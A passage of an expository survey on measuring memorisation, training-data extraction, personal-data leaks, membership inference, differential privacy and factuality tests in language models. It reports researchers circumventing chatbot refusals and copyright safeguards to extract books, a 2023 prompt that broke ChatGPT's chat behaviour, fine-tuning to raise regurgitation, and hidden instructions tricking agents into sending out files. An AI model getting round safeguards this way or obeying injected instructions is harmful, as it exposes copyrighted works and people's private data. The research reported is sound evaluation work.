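The difference between 68.5% and 12.3% may matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. On that view, 12.3% is the relevant figure. (Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including the suits against Meta and Anthropic.) The first rulings conflict. A Munich court found in November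 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the images in its training data. No US court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

For privacy, the memorised share matters to someone who wants their data removed from the model, while the extractable share is closer to what an attacker could obtain.

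### The argument that models complete text they never saw

Two papers from 2025 question whether reproducing a text is good evidence of having memorised it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When they gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, it wrote the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

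One of the surviving passages comes from a website about family names. Given a prompt that ends "Where did the Irish McSweeney family", the model continues with "come from?" and a question about the family crest. The site uses the same wording for other surnames, so deleting the McSweeney page leaves the template in the data. Liu and colleagues picked a few surviving passages at random and found near-copies of each in the training data. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the new model still completed about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

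*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, deleting 1,000 passages. Many of the training texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting exact copies is a weak way to remove them.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that near-copies of training text count as training text, because the model was trained on the same content. A model that completes a passage after training on near-copies of it has therefore memorised it. This seems right for much of the 40%, and the Roman numerals are the kind of predictable text that controls would catch. But the reply overstates the disagreement. It describes Liu and colleagues as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, whereas they report a high overlap between the passages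 a model completes and its training data. They mainly criticise deciding whether a text was "in the training data" by looking for exact matching runs of tokens. They found no case of what they call "creative generalization", so their paper doesn't support the claim that models reproduce long original passages that were not in their training data in any form. The endings in their main experiment were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum.

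In a second experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters that the models had almost certainly never seen, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After brief further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters wrote out the original word for word. A developer could therefore train a model to recite a text and truthfully report that the training data contains no exact copy of even a short passage from it.

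Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to the inference itself. A model that adds two numbers correctly needn't have seen that sum before. They count as memorised only the information that a model has about a text beyond what a good general model would have. In practice, they compare the probability that the model gives the text with the probability from a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data:

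memorised bits = log₂ [ max(P_model, P_reference) / P_reference ]

If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the tested model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the tested model gives the text no higher probability than the reference model does, the memorised amount is zero. This method also compares against a baseline of predictability, using a second model as the control instead of a second text.

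To find the most that a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data.

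A model of that size therefore can't have memorised most of its training data, assuming the estimate holds for models 400 times larger than the largest in the experiment. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough to store several thousand novels in plain text, so the capacity estimate is compatible with near-complete memorisation of some books and is not proof that models don't memorise their training data.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text without duplicates. With a very small training set, a model could complete every training passage from a 32-token prompt. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for unseen passages, so they attribute the remaining successes to generalisation. They reached this conclusion by comparing seen and unseen text, much as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* recommends. Their data differs from real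 training sets mainly in lacking repeated texts, which make up most of what models memorise.

The objection about near-copies also applies here, since any left among the unseen passages would make the two rates look more alike. It seems weaker here than against Liu and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues started from a collection its makers had already deduplicated and then removed the remaining exact duplicates. Some near-copies could still have survived both steps.

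Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Based on the same experiments, Morris and colleagues predict that a standard test will do no better than chance on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as they say all contemporary models have. The prediction is about average texts, so a test might still work on a famous novel.

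### Where good controls do not exist

Some texts have no matched controls. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large training set, and there are no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. Researchers can use unseen mysteries by other writers, or unseen English prose in general, but the comparison then shows only that the model predicts the Holmes stories better than those texts. Part of the difference could be due to Conan Doyle's style, which the model has learned from the many works that imitate or discuss him.

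Memorisation is hard to test in very short texts because almost any sequence of one or two tokens occurs somewhere in the training data, leaving little unseen text of that length to use as a control.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to rely on publication dates, and new text often contains old text. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Leaving such passages in the control makes the test too cautious. A poor match between candidates and controls can cause the opposite error. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 may mention more people and events that are absent from the model's training data, which would make them harder to predict than older entries for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The threshold would then be too low, and the actual false-positive rate would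 be higher than the stated one.

When the match is doubtful, researchers can use several controls and apply the strictest threshold to every text. In the book study, researchers applied the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, 10⁻²¹, to all the books, although the threshold for *The Hunger Games* on its own was a million times lower.

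## Testing deployed chatbots for memorised text

The tests described so far need a model's probabilities, its training data or both. For the chatbots that most people use, outsiders have neither.

The standard test gives a model half of a passage and checks whether it produces the other half. This doesn't suit chatbots, which usually reply with a comment or a question. Refusals and filters can also hide what a model has memorised. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, included multiple-choice questions that involved looking up words in existing works. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models made most of the refusals, usually on copyright grounds, while Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models hardly ever refused. Refusal rates measure how often a model declines a request, so these results don't show that the models differ in what they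 have memorised.

Developers can change a chatbot's model or filters at any time, so a test result applies only to the version tested on that date, and other researchers may be unable to reproduce it.

Developers keep their training data secret, so the main evidence that a text was in the training data and has been extracted is a match between the chatbot's output and the text. The match therefore has to be too long and too unusual to be a coincidence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* based its 50-token minimum on a comparison between a large training set and news articles written after the set was created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded predictable text such as lists of numbers. A match that meets these conditions is strong evidence that the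 model trained on the text, but it doesn't show where the developer got it.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The same paper reported the first large extraction of memorised text from a commercial chatbot. The researchers first prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, with a few random words from Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of the tokens in its replies were part of a 50-token copy of known web text, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Chat training therefore seemed to prevent the model from repeating memorised text.

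The researchers then found an unusual type of request that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling web pages, some of it training data. The share of copied tokens rose about 150-fold, to around 3%, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different memorised examples. These included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a website's terms of service, which was the longest example at over 4,000 characters.

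The researchers had not seen the training data, so they combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches to the chatbot's outputs. This method misses any training text outside the collection. They also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, while the automatic search had found 70.

The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 examples for the same $200, but its introduction still gives "more than 10,000", so citations may use either number. Neither can be converted to a share of ChatGPT's training data, because the size of that data is unknown. The 2023 paper also suggests that the model had memorised hundreds of millions of 50-token strings, about a gigabyte of text. That figure is a guess, because it assumes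 that ChatGPT would behave like the much smaller GPT-Neo if queried far more often.

Another experiment in the 2023 paper matters more for judging a reassuring test result. The researchers ran the standard test on the 1,000 longest strings they had extracted, which the model had certainly memorised. The chat model completed 3.5% of them exactly, compared with 75% for its non-chat counterpart. A tester using only the standard test on the chatbot would have missed nearly all of this memorisation.

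### What OpenAI fixed

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that this attack no longer works but that the general problem remains, because blocking one type of request doesn't remove memorised text from the weights.

The 10,000 examples are a past result from one model, and the attack did not work on models in general. It failed on GPT-4, and on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro it recovered text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113.

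Nasr and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. OpenAI sells this as a service. Fine-tuning raised the share of output tokens that were part of a 50-token copy of web text from 0.08% to 16.9% for GPT-3.5, and from 0.60% to 11.4% for GPT-4. The paper gives the increase for GPT-3.5 as 210-fold in one place and over 900-fold in another, because it uses two starting rates, 0.08% and 0.02%. The researchers expect this method to be harder to block without major changes to the service.

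Cooper (2026), a co-author of both versions of the ChatGPT study, points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a fine-tuned model is no longer the product the public uses. Its output is good evidence of what the original training left in the weights, but poor evidence of what a ChatGPT user would receive.

### Thirteen books and four chatbots

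Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, asked whether chatbots would reproduce whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' programming interfaces rather than their consumer apps. All thirteen books except *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in copyright in the United States. The team mostly chose books that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so the sample is far from random.

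In the main experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot only a short passage from the opening of each book and asked it to continue, so it could not have copied the rest from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed their refusals.

The output was rarely a perfect copy, so requiring exact matches would have missed much of it, while counting every short match would have let in ordinary phrases. The team's measure, near-verbatim recall, deals with both problems by joining matches that belong together before discarding the short ones:

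1. Find the runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them.
3. Discard every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks if no more than ten words separate them.
5. Discard every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
6. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

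Both joining steps also require the gap to be about equally long in the book and in the output, which prevents the program from joining unrelated passages. In one 150-word passage of *Frankenstein*, small differences had split Claude's output into six runs. Joined, they made a block of 141 matching words, excluding the words in the gaps, which was long enough to count. Gemini's output for *The Da Vinci Code* also shared runs of words with the novel, but none were long enough to count even after joining, so the score was zero.

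A hundred words are about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the usual minimum, and a match of that length is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The measure is more likely to undercount copied text than to overcount it, since it leaves out passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. It also excludes imitation, such as the scenes GPT-4.1 wrote with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* in largely different words. Those scenes might raise copyright questions, but they aren't extraction.

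As a control, the team used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models continued its opening correctly, so the experiment stopped there. The control supports the first step of the test, but the scoring rule was never applied to an unseen book, so confidence in the scores depends on the length of the matches.

The percentages from this method cannot be compared with those in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the disputed paper that counts five-word matches. According to Cooper, that paper pools matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains, and accepts them anywhere in the book. Its top scores of 85–90% look similar to the highest scores of Ahmed and colleagues but measure something much weaker.

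### What came out, and at what price

The best-known results are for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the run | Refusals circumvented at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

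A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower scores of 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9% for the same runs. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion, but someone checking a quotation may find either set.

The Harry Potter result is unusual, even among these books. Of the 45 runs listed in the appendix, 34 recovered less than 10% of the book. Eight of the other 11 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but only 2% of *Beloved*. For *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, the test failed at the first step with every model. The evidence that chatbots can reproduce entire books is therefore limited to one chatbot and four very famous books, and it does not support the general claim that chatbots reproduce the books they trained on.

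A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700.

Each reported cost covers only one run, with settings the researchers had already found to work. Gemini's run cost $2.44, but all the runs with different settings for that book cost $171.26 together. With Claude, a single run often cost more than $100. Ahmed and colleagues agree that piracy is an easier way to obtain a novel. The results matter because they show what the models had memorised and that the safeguards did not reliably stop them from reproducing it.

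### Why the scores do not rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly reject using the table to conclude that Claude memorises most and GPT-4.1 least. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible, and they usually reported only one run per book. They circumvented initial refusals for only two models, and more effort with Gemini or Grok might have changed their scores. The paper's description of Gemini and Grok as "not jailbroken" applies only to the start of the test. Google's safeguards against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early Gemini runs, and the researchers found ways around them.

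GPT-4.1 scored low mainly because it typically refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. A more intensive procedure that supplied text from every chapter recovered more, so the 4.0% is not an estimate of how much of the novel GPT-4.1 had memorised. The model also refused inconsistently, sometimes turning down a request and later granting the identical one.

The scores are also not an exact guide to how the consumer apps would have behaved. In an early trial with the ChatGPT website, the team obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably extract through the programmers' interface. This informal observation suggests that the apps were not necessarily safer.

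All four models have since had successors, and no comparable test of the chatbots on offer in late 2026 seems to have been published. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cover them either, since it used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of them newer than 2025. The four models' scores describe only how those models behaved in the late summer of 2025, and citing them for "current chatbots" assumes that nothing has changed.

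### The rates that developers publish

Developers have the training data, so they can run the standard test themselves. Nasr and colleagues list Google's reports on its PaLM, PaLM 2 and Gemma models among those that include such tests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports, citing the PaLM 2 report among others, that many models complete roughly 1% of their training data when given prompts of about 50 tokens.

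A developer's reported rate of 1% and a chatbot's 95.8% could both be true of the same model, because the first is an average over passages from the whole training set and the second is the share of a single famous book that the chatbot reproduced. The average is more useful to a developer checking whether a new model memorises more than the last one, because nobody chose the passages for their fame.

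The two kinds of test also measure different things. The developers tested models without chat training, so their rates show how much memorised text the models produce without refusals or filters. The results of outside tests also depend on the chatbot's refusals and filters, and on the testers' skill in getting past them. A near-zero rate for a finished chatbot under the standard test would be weak evidence that it had memorised little, because ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of strings it had certainly memorised. A low rate for the model before chat training would be much more informative.

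Neither kind of figure measures how often ordinary users receive memorised text. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a "regurgitation rate" of 0.00012% that is in dispute in court. The meaning of that rate depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of conversations, it would be about 840 in every 700 million. If it is a share of tokens, it would be about 170 times lower than the 0.02% measured for ChatGPT in 2023 with random prompts.

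## Testing for leaks of personal data

Most of the text that extraction tests recover is not private. Before treating reproduced text as a privacy breach, a reader should ask four questions about it:

- Does it identify a person? Many phone numbers and addresses online belong to businesses.
- Was it already public? A model adds little if a search engine finds the same details. Public text can disappear, though, and in their GPT-2 study Carlini and colleagues extracted some content that was no longer online.
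- Is it correct? GPT-2 also wrote a story about a real murder and blamed it on a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting. That could do serious harm, but as a false accusation rather than a leak.
- Could an outsider obtain it without already having it? If the test prompt is the first half of a private email, only someone with the email can run the test.

### Personal details in extracted text

Of the 604 memorised samples from GPT-2, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details. Half of those 32 concerned businesses. The other 16 contained private individuals' contact details and made up 2.6% of the memorised samples and 0.9% of the 1,800 candidates that the researchers checked. The researchers had picked candidates that showed signs of memorisation, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often GPT-2 discloses such details.

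The 2023 attack on ChatGPT produced a much higher figure. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* searched 15,000 outputs for anything that looked like personal data, then looked up each result in a collection of web text. It found memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% really did.

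The 16.9% is a share of outputs obtained by an attack, not of ordinary ChatGPT answers. The search also covered fax numbers, web addresses and social media names. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of people affected as "dozens", which is probably the better guide to the scale of the privacy problem.

### Looking up a particular person

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested whether someone who knows only a name can get the matching email address from a language model. They used 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, which are in the training data of the GPT-Neo models. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow an obvious pattern of first and last name.

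Given the 200 tokens before an address, the largest model tested completed 8.8% of the addresses. This doesn't help an outsider, since anyone who has the preceding text can read on to the address. Given only the name, the model produced at most 1.24% of the addresses, and only with a prompt that imitated the header of a quoted email. Plainer prompts yielded at most one address. For addresses not in the training data, the header prompt was right 0.19% of the time, so most of the 1.24% seems to come from memorisation.

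Accuracy rose to 37% when the prompt included five other addresses from the same domain. A simple rule that copied the naming pattern got 47%, so the increase is not by itself evidence of a leak.

Models leak more when a developer fine-tunes them on a small private collection. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They then sampled about four million tokens from each model with an empty prompt, and discarded any personal details that GPT-2 could produce before the fine-tuning. The large GPT-2 fine-tuned on the human rights cases reproduced 23% of the personal details in that training data, and about 30% of the details it generated were real. The share reproduced was lower for the reviews (14%) and the emails (7%).

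An attacker with more information did better. Given a redacted court document and 100 candidates for a missing detail, the attacker picked the right one 70% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

### Real details and invented ones

A model can write a string that looks like an email address but belongs to nobody. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran seven older open-weight models and checked every address the models wrote against the Enron part of the training data. In 5,000 replies to prompts such as "please send an email to", a GPT-Neo model wrote on average 1,632 different strings in the format of an email address. Only 27 were in the Enron data. Some others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the training data, so 27 is a lower bound on the number of leaks, but counting all 1,632 would greatly overstate it.

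A blank email header worked much better as a prompt. With it, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J produced 374 real addresses per run, nearly as many as the 413 it produced with the opening words of real emails. An outsider can therefore collect real addresses without any of the training text, but cannot choose whose addresses they get.

Repetition again made addresses much easier to recover. Across all models and prompts, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times.

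An address can be real without the model having memorised it, because many addresses are easy to guess from a name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of target

If the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number that differs from the phone number only in its last digit, the overlap is 0.9. The team tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the preceding text. Nearly all the successes had a high overlap, and the success rate was close to zero when the overlap was below 0.5.

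Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. Their result is good evidence against counting every correct completion as memorisation, but weaker evidence that models hold few personal details, because discarding prompts with a high overlap also discards any memorised address that resembles its owner's name, as many do. Luo and colleagues also used different models and training data from those in the Enron studies.

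Makhlouf and colleagues disagree and count a correct guess as a leak, since it still exposes a real person's address. But a guess that anyone could make from the name gives an attacker little new information. Phone numbers are better evidence of memorization because they can't be guessed from names. In the run with 27 real email addresses, the GPT-Neo model also wrote 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were real. The Enron data contains 27,262 numbers, so a random ten-digit guess would match one about three times in a million. Shared area codes and office prefixes improve those odds, but luck alone can't explain 15 matches.

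### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, but that fact can itself be private. If a hospital trains a model on the notes of cancer patients, finding that someone's note was among them reveals their diagnosis. For an ordinary web page, membership usually matters more for copyright than for privacy.

Most tests give each text a score, such as its average probability per token, and flag it as training data if the score is above a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

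A respectable score can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and someone runs it on 10,000 texts of which 100 are members. It flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only 10 of its 109 alarms, about 9%, are right. In general, if m is the share of members,

share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × m) / (hit rate × m + false-positive rate × (1 − m))

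Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of members and non-members. With m = 0.5, the same test would be right in 91% of its alarms.

Early successes also had a more basic flaw. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so a test could succeed by recognising newer topics. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), a classifier that did not use the language model identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best real attack on that benchmark.

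In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed the date difference by taking members and non-members from the same sources. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every source except computer code. Two likely reasons are that a model sees most training texts only about once and that unseen texts share wording with training texts. In the average unseen Wikipedia passage, about a third of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

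These attacks used little compute, so a stronger one might have worked. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of texts, so for any text the researchers could compare models trained on it with models that weren't, and check which group the target model resembled. When they trained the target in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. Ten passes raised it to about 0.8 for one model.

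The attack was only moderately reliable, even on the texts it scored highest. Half the texts in the pool were members, compared with 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts. If only 1 text in 100 had been a member, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean that about 2% of the flagged texts were members. None of the 713 was practical to extract either. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A successful membership test therefore does not show that anyone can extract the text from the model.

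The newest benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results. It matched members (texts in the training data) and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The matching worked, since a classifier given only the texts had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. The best of 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models averaged 0.68, and much of that came from a set of school mathematics problems that was unusually easy to detect. Undoing the matching changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42.

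*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference works better on many texts at once. This is because averaging the scores reduces noise. If one text gives an AUC of 0.6, the average score of 100 texts would give about 0.99, provided the scores are independent and normally distributed. This helps a publisher with a large archive more than a person worried about a single page. Averaging also magnifies the effect of any mismatch between the two groups, so the controls need to be even better.

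Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack. Lukas and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.96 on their court-case model. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to smaller datasets and repeated passes through them. A finding about a fine-tuned model is weak evidence about the web data behind a general chatbot, and vice versa.

### Leaks that need no memorisation

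A model can work out private facts from text that doesn't state them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People who had read the profiles supplied the answers used for scoring, so the test covered only traits a careful reader could infer. The main danger is that a model does this far faster and more cheaply than a person.

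Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 525 synthetic conversations from the same line of research. Models with more training data generally inferred more, but the comparison is unreliable because Gemma-4-12B, one of the best performers, also graded the free-text answers, including its own.

The evidence on exposed chats comes from incidents involving real users. Besides the Grok conversations described earlier, Mireshghallah and Li list more than 225,000 OpenAI login credentials that appeared on criminal markets, though this number doesn't show how many people had their chats read. How much a breach exposes depends partly on how long companies keep conversations. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who don't opt out of training.

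Mireshghallah and Li also give an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment on a web page. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. This single example shows that the tool can find such details, but not how often it succeeds.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can repeat what the user told them. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put synthetic personal data into prompts for six models and then asked for it. They ran 100 trials per model for each of 11 types of data. On average, the models repeated the data in 52.3% of trials with a plain request and in 86.3% when told to reason step by step. With Llama 3.3, disclosure of email addresses rose from 1% to 100%.

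However, the two requests differed in format as well as reasoning, because the step-by-step version required a structured output with a list of steps, which may have encouraged copying. The data came from the same prompt, so repeating it harms the user only if someone else can read the output or the stored logs. The experiment is best read as a test of whether models follow an instruction not to repeat such data.

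An AI agent can itself cause a leak, because it may be able to both read private files and send messages. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can then trick it into sending out those files. Leaks also happen without an attacker, as in the case of the agent that sent a user's image to an outside tool.

Each channel has a different kind of evidence behind it:

| Channel | Best evidence | Main gap |
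|---|---|---|
| Training data in outputs | Verified extraction of real contact details, and the Lee Luda case from ordinary use | How often ordinary users of current chatbots receive such details |
| Membership inference | Large controlled experiments, with weak results for single texts in pre-training data | Models as large as today's leading chatbots |
| Inference of personal traits | High accuracy on real Reddit profiles | How often people use models this way, and with what effect |
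| Exposed chats | Incidents involving hundreds of thousands of conversations | How many people suffered harm |
| Reasoning traces | A controlled test with synthetic data | How often anyone other than the user sees the traces |
| Agents | Individual incidents | Any rate in ordinary use |

The evidence of actual exposure is strongest for chats, which can be exposed without any attack on the model. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 privacy papers and found that 92% covered memorisation or cryptographic protection for chats. At most 8% covered the inference of personal traits, leaks through agents or the gathering of scattered public facts.

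### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. During training, the algorithm caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that the model would have come out much the same without that record. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

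P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Under the formula, the hit rate of a membership inference test also can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most about 7.4% of members, and the test in the example above, which caught 10%, would be impossible.

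With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. Protection in practice can be much better than the guarantee. When Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, the share of personal details they could extract from the court-case model fell from 23% to 3%, and membership inference did no better than chance.

The remaining 3% points to a limit of the method. Differential privacy protects individual records, but the same fact can occur in many of them. If several colleagues mention Jane Doe's cancer in their emails, the guarantee hides whether any one of them wrote about it, but the model may still learn the diagnosis. For a fact in five records, an ε of 2 becomes 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Removing personal details from the text before training helps, but automatic tools miss some. Both measures also make the model less accurate.

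Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a model with one billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from its training data and detected no memorisation. The protection reduced the model's general ability to roughly the level of unprotected models from about five years earlier. The test result is reassuring but not surprising, since small models memorise relatively little anyway. The guarantee is more valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. It does not cover facts repeated across many sequences or anything a user types into the finished model.

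### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers have a reason to argue that their models contain no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

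The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". But its test covers deliberate attacks, so a low leak rate in everyday conversations would not be enough to pass. A model that answers a blank email header with hundreds of real addresses would probably fail. If membership inference worked poorly on a model, that would support the developer's case but not prove it, because extraction and membership tests can give different results for the same text.

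In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every holder. That depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The judgment is relevant to whether a language model's weights are personal data, but it doesn't decide the question, because the case was about comments passed to a consultancy.

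## Measuring whether a model's answers are true

A truthfulness test compares a model's output with the facts, whereas a leak test compares it with the training data. The people who build a truthfulness test must therefore first settle what the facts are. They must also decide which questions to ask, how to grade the answers, and how to treat a model that says it doesn't know, since that last choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

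### How a factuality test is built

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in late 2024, shows the process in a simple form. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, on subjects from art to television. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The main steps are:

1. Choose questions with a single answer that will not change over time.
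2. Find evidence for each answer and record it as the reference answer.
3. Keep the questions that leading models find hard. When SimpleQA came out, GPT-4o and Claude each got fewer than half right.
4. Put the questions to a model, and have a second model, the grader, compare each reply with the reference answer. The grader marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.
5. Combine the marks into a score.

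*HalluLens* (2025), which presents a rival set of tests, lists one more of SimpleQA's criteria: every question had to be answerable as of 2023.

Reference answers can be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports errors in SimpleQA's reference answers and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, with better instructions for the grader. Such errors matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that a reply can fail an exact-match test because the reference list lacks a valid variant of the answer, so a failed match doesn't by itself prove that the model hallucinated.

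Keeping only hard questions makes it easier to tell good models apart, but the resulting error rate does not estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users, even when the questions cover subjects that many users have shown interest in. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with such questions and kept only those that were difficult for models. Every answer had to be in Wikipedia, which the models had probably trained on, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in the training data.

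### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

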